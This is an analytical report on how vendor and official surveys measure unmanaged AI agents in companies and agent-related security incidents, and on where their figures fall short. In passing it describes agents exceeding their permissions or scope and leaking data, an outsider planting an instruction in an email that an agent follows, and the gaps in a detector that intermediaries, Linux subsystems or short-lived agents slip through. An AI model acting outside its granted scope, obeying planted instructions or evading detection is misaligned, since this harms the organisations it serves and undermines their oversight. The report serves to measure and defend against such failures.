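In the Arkose survey of February 2026, 87% of respondents agreed that agents with legitimate credentials pose a greater insider threat than human employees. This figure records opinion, and neither it nor the survey's other striking number measures anything that had happened. To test that opinion, somebody would have to compare the harm done by agents and by employees, taking into account how many there are of each and what they can access.

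The opinion also varies with the respondent's job. All of the AI executives agreed, as did 91% of fraud leaders, 85% of security leaders and 76% of identity leaders. The overall figure therefore depends partly on how many people Arkose Labs recruited from each group. Identity leaders, who manage accounts and permissions, agreed least. Arkose suggests that the risk seems more familiar and less urgent to them because they already manage service accounts and automated credentials. Their lower agreement may reflect complacency or greater knowledge of the subject.

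The other figure is that 97% of respondents expect a serious security or fraud incident driven by AI agents within 12 months. This is a forecast, and the 12 months don't end until February 2027. It also measures how many people expect an incident, not how likely one is. If every respondent thought an incident had a 60% chance of happening, all of them could truthfully say they expected one, but only about 60% of them would turn out to be right.

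Arkose also used a broad definition that covers financial loss, disruption, effects on customers and regulatory exposure, and includes attacks by outsiders' agents as well as failures of a company's own. A bank that expects criminals to use AI agents against its customers would count toward the 97% even if it had no agents itself. The figure therefore can't support a claim about unmanaged agents in the workplace.

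Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in February that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents. The identity company Strata paid for the survey. The doubts may be well founded, but the figure doesn't show how many respondents had failed such an audit, or had taken one. By contrast, respondents to the Token Security survey who said they had found an unknown agent were reporting an experience. They may have misreported it, but a company could check the claim against its own records.

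### The defence of commissioned surveys

Sponsors of these surveys generally disclose their role. The Aembit report names the company that paid for the survey and says that the company helped write the questions, and Arkose discloses that a marketing company ran its survey. Michelle McLean of the security company StackRox told SecurityWeek that a vendor's motive "does not negate the validity of all the data". She recommends judging a survey by whether the vendor publishes the method, the full list of questions and the raw answers. The Aembit survey does fairly well by that standard. Baron published the detailed results, which makes the misleading headline easy to correct.

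Readers need to know more than who paid for a survey to judge its sample. AAPOR also expects researchers to disclose how they recruited respondents, whether they paid them and how they checked the quality of the answers. The methodology sections for the Aembit and Arkose surveys describe the kinds of people who took part but cover none of these points.

Surveys can also capture knowledge that no system records. Logs may show that an agent used an account, but not that three departments each think another is responsible for it. The only practical way to learn this is to ask people. In the Aembit survey, 9% of respondents said that nobody clearly owns agents' identity and access, and 63% said that different teams describe agents inconsistently. A manager's impression that agents have too much access may likewise draw on many small observations, even if the manager can't quantify them.

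Heather Paunet of the security company Untangle argued that repeated surveys can identify trends. This can work even if every figure is too high. Suppose that companies with an incident are always three times as likely to respond as the others. If the true share rises from 20% to 30%, the survey's figure rises from 43% to 56%, which overstates both shares but correctly shows an increase. But if incidents become so ordinary that affected companies are no longer more likely to respond, the survey's figure falls from 43% to 30% while the true share rises. A trend is therefore reliable only to the extent that the questions and recruitment stay consistent. The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys for Strata, Aembit and Token Security came out within a few months of one another, for different sponsors, so they don't form a series.

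Perhaps the best argument for the surveys is that some of their figures may be too low, since people can't report an agent they haven't found or an incident they haven't noticed. According to TechIntelPro, 68% of respondents to the Token Security survey were highly confident in their visibility into their agents, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half were therefore in both groups. Some may have become confident because they found those agents, but others probably still have agents they haven't found.

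If 40% of companies had an incident but only half of those noticed it, and 10% of the companies without an incident wrongly reported one, a survey would show just 26%. A sceptic can't cut every reported figure by half, because surveys can undercount incidents as well as overcount them, and nobody knows by how much.

Vendors can pay for better surveys. Martin-Vegue praises a 2021 report by the network company Cisco and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. They drew a random sample from a list of the people they wanted to study and took care to remove bias from the questions. A survey of agents done the same way would have a meaningful margin of error, although respondents still couldn't report agents that their companies had never found.

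## How many agents are unmanaged?

Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, estimates that large companies in the US and UK run about 3 million agents and that around half of them are at risk of "going rogue", meaning that nobody monitors them. Other studies look for agents missing from a company's inventory, which is a different problem, because a company can know about an agent without monitoring it. Neither kind of study has produced a reliable total.

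### Gravitee's calculation

The market research company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners for Gravitee in December 2025, according to CSO Online. They reported a mean of 36.9 agents per company. Gravitee multiplied this by the number of businesses with at least 250 employees, which it took from government estimates as 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK:

(77,000 + 8,250) × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million

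Published accounts differ on how many of these agents are unmonitored. Gravitee announced that 47% "are not actively monitored and not secured", while CSO Online puts the unmonitored share at 53%. A DEV Community post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, cites Gravitee's report for the opposite reading, that companies monitor or secure only 47.1% of their agents on average. There are 1.48 million unmonitored agents if the share is 47%, and 1.67 million if it is 53%.

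The 53% figure is probably right. Two accounts support it, and whoever wrote the announcement could easily have mistaken the monitored share for the unmonitored one. The announcement also contradicts itself, describing the ungoverned agents as both "nearly half" of 3 million and "more than 1.5 million", which would be more than half. The sample size also varies between accounts, with nocode.tech (2026) giving 919 organisations instead of 750.

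The mix-up changes the total by only about 190,000 agents, because both shares are close to half. A larger error could come from multiplying companies' average share by the total number of agents. Suppose one company has 10 agents and monitors none of them, and another has 990 and monitors them all. The average unmonitored share is 50%, and multiplying that by 1,000 agents gives 500 unmonitored agents, when there are only 10. The multiplication is accurate only if companies with many agents monitor about the same share of them as companies with few.

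### The number of firms and the average per firm

Gravitee's figure of 77,000 US firms with at least 250 employees looks too high. Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024), an investment company's chart of Census Bureau data, shows 88,023 firms with 100 to 499 employees in 2021 and 19,688 with 500 or more. For Gravitee's figure to be right, 65% of the firms with 100 to 499 employees would need to have at least 250. That is unlikely, because larger firms are much rarer than smaller ones.

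A different calculation gives about 50,000 US firms with 250 or more employees. TechInformed, citing Federal Reserve tables, reports that firms of this size make up 0.9% of US firms. *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*, a Census Bureau article reprinted by Morris County EDC, gives 5.58 million employer firms with fewer than 500 staff in 2023. Adding the larger firms makes about 5.6 million, and 0.9% of that is roughly 50,000. With this count, Gravitee's method gives 2.15 million agents instead of 3.15 million.

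A few very large answers could also account for much of the mean. If 1% of respondents, or seven or eight people, answered 2,000, they would contribute 20 agents to the mean of 36.9 (0.01 × 2,000), and everyone else would average about 17. Those answers may be correct, but the mean would still be too high if companies with that many agents were more common in the survey than among large firms generally. A few large answers would affect a median much less, but neither Gravitee's announcement nor CSO Online gives one.

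Many of the answers were probably guesses. In its autumn 2025 survey of 285 professionals for Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. In the same survey, 58% estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, which is consistent with Gravitee's mean but also with a mean several times smaller. The alliance thought these answers showed confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

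Gravitee's method also assigns the average number of agents to every large firm, although many of these firms report not using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% among firms with 250 or more employees. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found 49% for businesses of that size in June 2026. If only the firms that use AI had agents, and they averaged 36.9 each, the total would be about 830,000. That total would be too low if Gravitee's respondents included companies without agents, because their zeros would already have lowered the average.

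The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Firms | Agents per firm | Total agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee's figures | 85,250 | 36.9 | 3.15 million |
| 50,000 US firms instead of 77,000 | 58,250 | 36.9 | 2.15 million |
| 50,000 US firms, leaving out 1% who answered 2,000 | 58,250 | 17.1 | 0.99 million |
| 50,000 US firms, agents only at firms that report AI use | 22,500 | 36.9 | 0.83 million |
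| All three changes | 22,500 | 17.1 | 0.38 million |

Direct evidence supports only the correction to the number of US firms. The other rows show how the estimate would change if a suspicion turned out to be true, so 380,000 isn't a better estimate than 3.15 million.

### Why unmonitored agents are not all "at risk of going rogue"

Gravitee uses "going rogue" for any behaviour that a company didn't intend or want, from a wrong decision to a data leak. Any agent can make a wrong decision, whether or not it is monitored. David Shipley of the training company Beauceron Security told CSO Online that "100% of AI agents have the potential to go rogue". If he is right, all 3.15 million agents could go rogue in this sense, not only the unmonitored ones.

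Monitoring mainly affects how soon people notice a problem. An unmonitored agent that summarises public news can do little damage, whereas a monitored payment agent can send money to a thief before anyone reads the alert. To estimate the number of dangerous agents, Gravitee would need to know what each agent can access and how likely it is to fail. Gravitee also reports that 88% of firms had a confirmed or suspected incident, but that doesn't show that unmonitored agents caused them.

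The phrase "not actively monitored and not secured" is unclear. Respondents might disagree about whether an agent with narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, but no live monitoring, counts as secured.

Gravitee's figure mostly covers agents that companies know they have but don't monitor, because respondents can't report agents they haven't found. Agents missing from every inventory would add to it.

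### Companies that have found an unknown agent

The Token Security survey comes closer to measuring those missing agents. Of its respondents, 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, half of them more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the result under a headline stating that 82% of enterprises "Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", but the companies had already found these agents and may since have given them owners or shut them down.

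A company that has found one unknown agent may well have others, but the 82% can't show how many. Suppose a company has u hidden agents and a chance d of finding each one during the year. Its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^u

Two companies can be equally likely to report finding a hidden agent but have very different numbers left. A company with 3 hidden agents and a 44% chance of finding each during the year has an 82% chance of finding at least one. A company with 33 hidden agents and a 5% chance of finding each also has an 82% chance. If no new agents appeared, the first company would end the year with fewer than 2 hidden agents on average, and the second with about 31.

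The figure also rises when companies search harder. A company that has never looked for unknown agents will answer no even if it has some, and might find its first within days of buying a discovery tool. The remaining 18% may therefore have unknown agents too. A yes counts the same whether the company found one forgotten agent or five hundred with access to customer records.

Some of the agents people found may have been ordinary automations. Many were in internal automation environments, and 40% of respondents named office and business software with built-in automation. A scheduled script that follows fixed rules isn't an agent, but a respondent may not know whether a colleague has built a script or an agent.

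### Surveys that count assistants as agents

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* shows how much a definition can change a survey's result. The research company Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in March 2026 for Okta, which sells identity software. Among the executives, 92% reported widespread or moderate use of agents. The question defined agents fairly strictly, as "autonomous systems that can make decisions and take action without human intervention", but then listed Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Einstein and GitHub Copilot as examples.

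GitHub Copilot can work as an agent, but programmers also use it to suggest the next few lines of code, which they accept or reject. Microsoft Copilot can draft an email that an employee edits and sends. An executive whose staff use the products only in these ways could truthfully tick "widespread", because the question names the products. Yet the company might have no agents under the definition Canale and Soulis use, which requires a loop and tools that act.

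The workers' answers suggest the same problem, since 68% said they used AI agents and only 62% said they used chatbots. In another question, Okta gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of AI tools, and Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent. An employee who asked ChatGPT and Copilot to shorten the same paragraph would count as having used one tool and one agent.

Okta also found that 52% of workers who had used AI at work in the previous three months had at some point used an AI tool without explicit approval. The share ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the US. These figures cover chatbots as well as agents and include any past use, so they don't show how many unapproved agents are still running.

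Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work. The figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, not of employees in general, so it isn't a direct count of people who use unmanaged agents. These professionals may have a good idea of what staff do, but staff tend to hide unapproved use from them.

### What Microsoft's telemetry counts

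Telemetry avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on people's memory or understanding of a question. Microsoft's figure, that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents, comes from records of its own products. It covers agents that customers made with two low-code tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, and used during the last 28 days of November 2025.

An agent counts as "active" if a company has put it into production and it has had at least one exchange with a user, or one run without a user, within 28 days. A company with 100,000 employees would therefore count if one agent had answered one question in that time. The 80% figure measures how widely large companies have tried these tools, not how heavily they use them. It leaves out agents made with other companies' products, so the share of Fortune 500 companies with any agent is probably higher.

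Microsoft's announcement of the findings, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026), also breaks the agents down by industry. Manufacturing accounts for 13% of them and retail for 9%, but Microsoft doesn't publish the total number of agents.

The data also don't show how many of these agents are unmanaged. *Cyber Pulse* states that some agents have the IT department's approval and others don't, but gives no numbers for either group. In *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl*, Microsoft cites the 80% and adds that the agents often operate "without centralized oversight", but gives no figure for this either. Agents made in Copilot Studio are among the easier ones to find because Microsoft's own systems record them.

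### A scan of developers' machines

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) covers computers that Microsoft's figure leaves out. The security company scanned programmers' set-ups and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding tools, and 37% ran three or more. About one in seven developers with an MCP server had at least one security problem in the set-up, or roughly 7% of all developers scanned.

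These findings are more reliable than a manager's guess because software recorded what was installed. But an MCP server isn't an agent, and a developer may connect five servers to one agent or leave a server installed after giving up on it. The sample also included early adopters of Snyk's product for securing AI-assisted programming, who probably use more of these tools than other developers. The results would also be different for employees who aren't developers, such as accountants.

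Snyk didn't report how many of the servers were missing from companies' inventories. It wrote only that servers "may be installed on developer machines outside the centralized inventory". Canale and Soulis quote most of this sentence but replace "may be" with "were found", which presents a possibility as a finding. They also cite a later Snyk study of companies that use its discovery product, in which security teams saw roughly a third of their organisation's real "AI footprint". If that were true of agents, there would be about two hidden agents for every visible one. But an AI footprint can include much more than agents, and companies that buy a discovery product may do so because they already suspect a problem.

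Developers' own reports are more reassuring. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents use agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and its full title describes workplace agents as "mostly monitored". This is compatible with Snyk's concern, because a programmer can watch every step an agent takes without the security team knowing that the agent exists.

### Telling an agent from similar software

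A company could search its laptops to get its own count, but many agents are hard to recognise. A homemade agent may be a short Python script with no installer or product name. Security software often looks for suspicious behaviour instead, such as keeping an internet connection open and running commands, but many harmless programs do this too.

Canale and Soulis explain the difficulty with what they call behavioural twins. They describe a running program p by two kinds of evidence:

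x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

A program's behaviour includes which other programs it starts and when it connects to the internet. Its identity is the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both, so if one is an agent and the other is an ordinary script, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

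Their program, Agent Detector, therefore combines both kinds of evidence. It looks for a Windows program that is connected to a known language-model service and also runs commands. It also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for the internet addresses of model services.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop, which belonged to Canale. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that contacted real services with invalid keys and, in most cases, sent harmless commands to a command-line program. They added three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins. They ran everything five times with ordinary user rights and compared the results with those of three simpler detectors. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector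 caught it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with a web connection and a command line | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command line | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins, as expected, but they also flagged a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged neither the twins nor the installation, and it found all three AI components. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

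Canale and Soulis give several reasons to be cautious about the perfect score. They fixed two faults in the program after seeing it fail on this same test. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when it is easiest to recognise. With only 9 harmless workloads, zero false alarms is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

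The program's main weaknesses involve timing. It often identifies a model service from the computer's temporary record of the domain names it has looked up. For services that share their internet addresses with other websites, that record expired within five minutes, or within one minute for OpenAI. An hourly scan could therefore miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour. Scans at random moments detected an agent that connected only occasionally in 15 of 40 attempts. If such an agent worked all day and each scan had an independent 38% chance of detecting it, eight hourly scans would find it about 98% of the time.

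More scans wouldn't find some other agents. The program missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary service not in the catalogue, and another that ran inside a Linux system on the same laptop. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Scanning the laptop can't find agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud.

A scan can also pick up AI tools that nobody is using. On Canale's laptop, the program found leftover files from three AI tools that were no longer installed, and correctly labelled them as residue. It labelled two background services as active, although they run whether or not anyone uses the applications they belong to. As with Microsoft's figure, "active" doesn't necessarily mean that a person is using the agent.

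Canale and Soulis didn't try to measure how common unapproved agents are. They suggest doing so by informing the workforce, then running the detector silently across a group of employees for a few weeks. This would also start to supply the values missing from their model of compounding growth.

### Official business surveys

Government surveys avoid many of the sampling problems of vendor surveys, but they ask mostly about AI in general. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Around 117,000 of them, or about 10%, responded while the survey included extra questions on AI. With so few responding, the results could be biased if businesses that use AI were more or less likely than others to answer.

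About 18% of US businesses used AI in at least one function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The published results break AI use down by business function and by task, such as writing or document analysis, but not by whether the software acts as an agent.

Wording matters in official surveys too. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. A company that used AI only to draft emails might have answered no before the change and yes afterward. The counting method matters even more. TechInformed contrasts the 18% of firms that use AI with an estimate of 78% that weights firms by number of employees. A bakery counts as much as a bank in the first figure but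 far less in the second. The weighted figure may be the better guide to the number of agents, since large employers probably run most of them.

The UK's ONS sorts AI into large language models, image processing, robotics and other technologies, with no separate category for agents. It found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, while 55% of working people said they used it for work or education. Some of this gap may be shadow AI, but the 55% figure includes self-employed people and use for study. ONS also found that large businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI, so a survey that asks one person at a large company how many agents it has may not get an accurate answer.

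*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least 5 employees by telephone between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The 7% represents a few dozen companies in the sample.

DSIT's 1% and Okta's 92% differ for several reasons. DSIT included small firms, treated agentic AI as a separate technology and did its interviews a year earlier. Okta surveyed executives, 91% of whom led or oversaw teams responsible for AI, and counted Copilot. DSIT's figure is certainly out of date, because the use of agents has grown quickly since then. It also covers only what the person in charge of technology knew about, and DSIT warns that the survey can't provide insight into shadow AI.

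### Why there is no reliable range

The evidence doesn't support even a rough range for the number of unmanaged agents. Gravitee's method can give anything from a few hundred thousand to more than 3 million agents in total, depending on untested assumptions, and its unmonitored share comes from managers' estimates. There is no total for agents missing from inventories. The best-supported findings are that most of the largest US companies have at least one agent in use, and that many of the security professionals who answered the Token Security survey reported finding an unknown agent.

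A single company can get a better estimate by searching in two ways and comparing the results. Suppose a scan of laptops finds 60 agents, a review of login records finds 50, and 30 agents appear in both. The laptop scan found 30 of the 50 agents in the login records, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all agents, the company has about 100 (60 ÷ 0.6). The two searches together found 80 different agents, so about 20 remain hidden. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that agents missed by one search are no more likely than others to be missed by the second, which is doubtful for short-lived scripts that run on an employee's login. If such scripts tend to escape both searches, more than 20 agents are hidden.

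## How often do agents cause security incidents?

Published estimates range from about one company in five to almost nine in ten. Gravitee announced that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an incident involving an agent. *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), by NeuralTrust, which sells security for agents, found that only 19.5% of respondents reported one.

Four other surveys fall in between. The Cloud Security Alliance ran one for Token Security and another for Zenity, which also sells security for agents. It announced the Zenity survey in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The technology news site VentureBeat ran its own for *The agent security gap*. In *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the security vendor Cequence Security presents a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) did for it.

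| Who ran it, and for whom | Fieldwork | Respondents | Result | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, for itself | December 2025 | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | 88% | "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the last 12 months |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 65% | At least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past year |
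| EMA, for Cequence Security | Not given; published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | 65% | An agent acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access" |
| VentureBeat, for itself | June 2026 | 107 people at organisations with more than 100 employees | 54% | "a confirmed breach, or a near-miss caught before harm" |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 53% | Agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" |
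| The same survey for Zenity | The same | The same | 47% | "a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year" |
| NeuralTrust, for itself | August to September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | 19.5% | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" |

The NeuralTrust row gives the question that respondents answered. The other rows give published descriptions of the results, which may differ from the questions.

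### Near misses, suspicions and scope violations

VentureBeat's 54% consists of 18% who had a confirmed incident and 36% who had a near miss. If an agent tries to email a customer list to an outsider and a filter blocks the message, the company counts toward the 54% even though it lost nothing. Treating the 54% as the share of companies that had a confirmed incident overstates that share by a factor of three.

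The EMA result splits similarly, with 29% of respondents describing a measurable impact on their organisation and 35.6% a near miss (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). Measurable impact includes exposed data, disrupted operations, financial consequences and damage to reputation (SecurityInfoWatch, *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 2026). Just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, according to TechInformed.

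Near misses are still worth counting, because they show what would have happened without the filter. But a company that watches its agents closely will catch more near misses, so a high share of them may partly reflect good monitoring.

A scope violation is an action outside the task or permissions that people intended for the agent. An agent that opens the wrong folder while looking for an invoice has violated its scope, even if it reads nothing sensitive. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that such violations are a security matter because they correspond to familiar risks, including data exposure and unauthorised actions. That is a good reason to investigate them, but many will do no harm. An agent can also cause a serious incident without leaving its scope, for example by paying a false invoice that it had permission to pay. The 53% and the 47% in the Zenity survey therefore measure different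 things, and a company could be in either group without being in the other.

The 53% is also less definite than the press release suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports it as the share of respondents whose agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% said this never happens. The other 39% may have answered "rarely" or "often", or may not have known, so the share with at least one violation could be anywhere from 53% to 92%. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which takes the top of that range and counts "occasionally" as routine.

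Gravitee's question is the broadest because it covers both privacy and security incidents, whether confirmed or suspected. Gravitee's examples of what went wrong include agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information, so a company whose agent quoted last year's price might count. Gravitee doesn't give separate figures for confirmed and suspected incidents, so readers can't tell how many of the 88% knew that something had happened.

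Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of recorded security failures, uses a stricter standard. It defines an incident as an event that "compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset". A breach is an incident in which somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Suspicions, blocked attempts and harmless scope violations would not qualify as either. VentureBeat's 18% and EMA's 29% probably come closest to this standard. Each is about 36 percentage points below its source's headline figure, a gap roughly half as wide as the range of rates in the table.

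### Who answered and when

NeuralTrust's figure is low for a different reason. In its sample, 46% of organisations had not started using agents, so they were unlikely to have had an incident involving one. If all the incidents happened at the other 54%, about 36% of organisations with agents had an incident.

Most of those organisations were only running trials. About 23 organisations (14% of the sample) had fully deployed agents or were extending them across departments, but about 32 reported an incident, so at least nine of the 32 were still at the pilot stage or earlier. NeuralTrust thinks the rate was low because few companies had deployed agents, and expects it to rise.

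Agent use grew quickly over the following year, so later surveys should find more incidents if nothing else changes. But the dates don't explain the order of the results. VentureBeat's 54% is lower than Gravitee's 88% from December 2025, even though it comes from six months later and includes near misses.

The Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys are an even clearer example. In the autumn of 2025, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and in January 2026, 65% reported an agent-related incident. If both samples had been random, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, and this one is 18. Incidents may have become more common in those few months, but they are unlikely to have risen so fast. The word "security" may have led some people in the first survey to leave out ordinary mistakes. The two surveys may also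 have reached different kinds of people, and both are subject to the selection bias and false positives that affect any survey of volunteers.

The surveys also differ in company size: EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, while two-thirds of VentureBeat's respondents worked at organisations with 1,000 or fewer. EMA also included organisations that were still evaluating agents, which probably lowered its rate. With so many differences, it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the spread each one explains. Definitions have the largest effect that can be measured, because VentureBeat and EMA published breakdowns of their totals.

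### Did every incident harm the business?

In its announcement of the Token Security survey, the Cloud Security Alliance wrote, "No respondent reported experiencing zero material business impact." About 272 of the 418 respondents (65%) reported an incident. If the quoted sentence means what it seems to mean, all of those incidents did material harm.

It is hard to believe that all 272 companies with an incident were harmed. In the EMA survey, more than half of the respondents who had seen an agent act out of scope said they caught it before it did material damage. If just 5% of companies with an incident had escaped harm, the chance that a random sample of 272 would include none of them would be 0.95²⁷², or about one in a million.

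The simplest explanation is that respondents couldn't choose "no impact". The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement doesn't include the question or its list of answers, so we can't tell from it whether that answer was available. If it wasn't, the finding is a result of the questionnaire's design and isn't evidence about the incidents.

Even if the answer was available, the other options may have been broad enough to cover nearly everything. The announcement lists data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). Claw Times reports two more: unintended actions in business processes (41%) and delays to services (31%). Almost any mistake by an agent is an unintended action in a business process, so a respondent could choose that option for an error that did no harm. Some respondents may also have left harmless events out of their answer to the earlier question because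 they didn't consider them incidents.

The figures for individual effects are more useful than the claim about all of them. If the percentages refer to companies that had an incident, the 35% with financial losses are about 23% of all respondents. That is fairly close to EMA's figure of 29% for a measurable impact, though the two surveys asked different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't say how large the losses were.

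### IBM's study of companies that had a breach

Every year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM sponsors and analyses the study. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 20% of organisations said they had suffered a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI, and 13% reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The shares rose to 43% for shadow AI and 21% for organisations' own AI, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

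These percentages cover only organisations that had a breach. If 100 out of 1,000 companies had a breach last year, and shadow AI was involved in 43 of those cases, it would have played a part in a breach at 4.3% of all 1,000 companies. IBM's study excludes companies without a breach, so it can't be used to calculate the share for all companies. The press release from IBM (2026) is easy to misread, because its subheading says that more than 20% "of organizations" reported a breach targeting AI models or applications.

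Neither share measures incidents caused by agents. The 43% for shadow AI includes cases where employees paste customer records into a chatbot, which involves no agent. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the 21% covers attacks on AI systems, so it probably excludes cases where an agent leaked a file by mistake. The two shares also can't be added together, because one breach can count in both, for instance if an attacker broke into an unapproved AI application.

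The rise from 20% to 43% is large, but Ponemon draws a different sample each year. Emerging Europe reports that the researchers chose organisations by judgement and thought their list leaned toward companies with mature security programmes. They didn't test whether the organisations that refused to take part differed from the others. The rise may well be real, given how quickly staff have taken up AI tools, but it has no valid margin of error.

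IBM stresses that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Missing controls were less common across the whole study, but 60% of organisations still had no access controls on AI models and data. Every organisation in the study had a breach of some kind, so the study can't show how often organisations with good controls avoid one.

### Verizon's records and public lists of incidents

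Verizon uses case records instead of interviews. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, send it anonymised details. The 2026 edition of its report covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. These records can show what share of known breaches began in a certain way, but not what share of companies had a breach.

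Analysts sort each case into Verizon's seven main categories of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is specific to AI agents. If a payment agent sent one supplier's prices to another, an analyst would probably record an error. If an outsider caused the same leak by planting an instruction in an email, the analyst might record it as hacking or a social attack. An agent's part in a breach could therefore go unrecorded, so the absence of agents from these categories isn't evidence that they cause no breaches.

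Verizon's data on shadow AI comes from a separate source, software that watches for sensitive data leaving company devices. Uploads to AI services made shadow AI the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in that data. Most such uploads would not count as breaches under Verizon's definition, because nobody has confirmed that an unauthorised person saw the data. The report's section on generative AI covers criminals who use it, not companies whose agents go wrong. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) explains that Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 people or groups who had misused Claude.

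Verizon's data also stop in November 2025, before much of the growth in workplace agents. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says the data predate the latest models.

Some security companies keep public lists of failures involving agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* sorts real cases into three categories, including 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards and 22 of exposed data or secrets. Cyera acknowledges that security practitioners may not consider the first category serious when there was no clear impact. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a running list by the authorisation company Oso, mixes failures by agents with attacks and exploits.

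Incident lists show that certain failures happen, and often how. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running at the companies concerned or elsewhere. The lists grow when more agents fail, but also when journalists take more interest or companies disclose more.

The surveys also imply far more incidents than the lists contain. VentureBeat's result would suggest that 18% of the roughly 50,000 US firms with at least 250 employees, or about 9,000 firms, had a confirmed incident in a year. Cyera's list has 81 cases in the two categories above. Either most incidents are too minor to attract attention or stay secret, or the surveys greatly overstate how many there are. All three explanations are plausible, and the lists can't show how much each contributes.

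### Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. In the Zenity survey, 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low confidence or none. Among EMA's respondents, 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

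Companies often learn of a breach from somebody else. IBM's 2025 study found that companies' own security teams and tools discovered half of the breaches it covered. Outsiders with no bad intent reported 31%, and attackers revealed the other 19%, for instance by demanding a ransom. Seven organisations in the EMA survey said they most often learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. A company that doesn't detect a failure itself may never find out about it if no outsider sees it, or if the one who does has a reason to keep quiet.

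Organisations in IBM's 2025 study took an average of 181 days to identify a breach. If leaks by agents take that long to identify, a survey about the past 12 months will miss many that occurred in the last six months.

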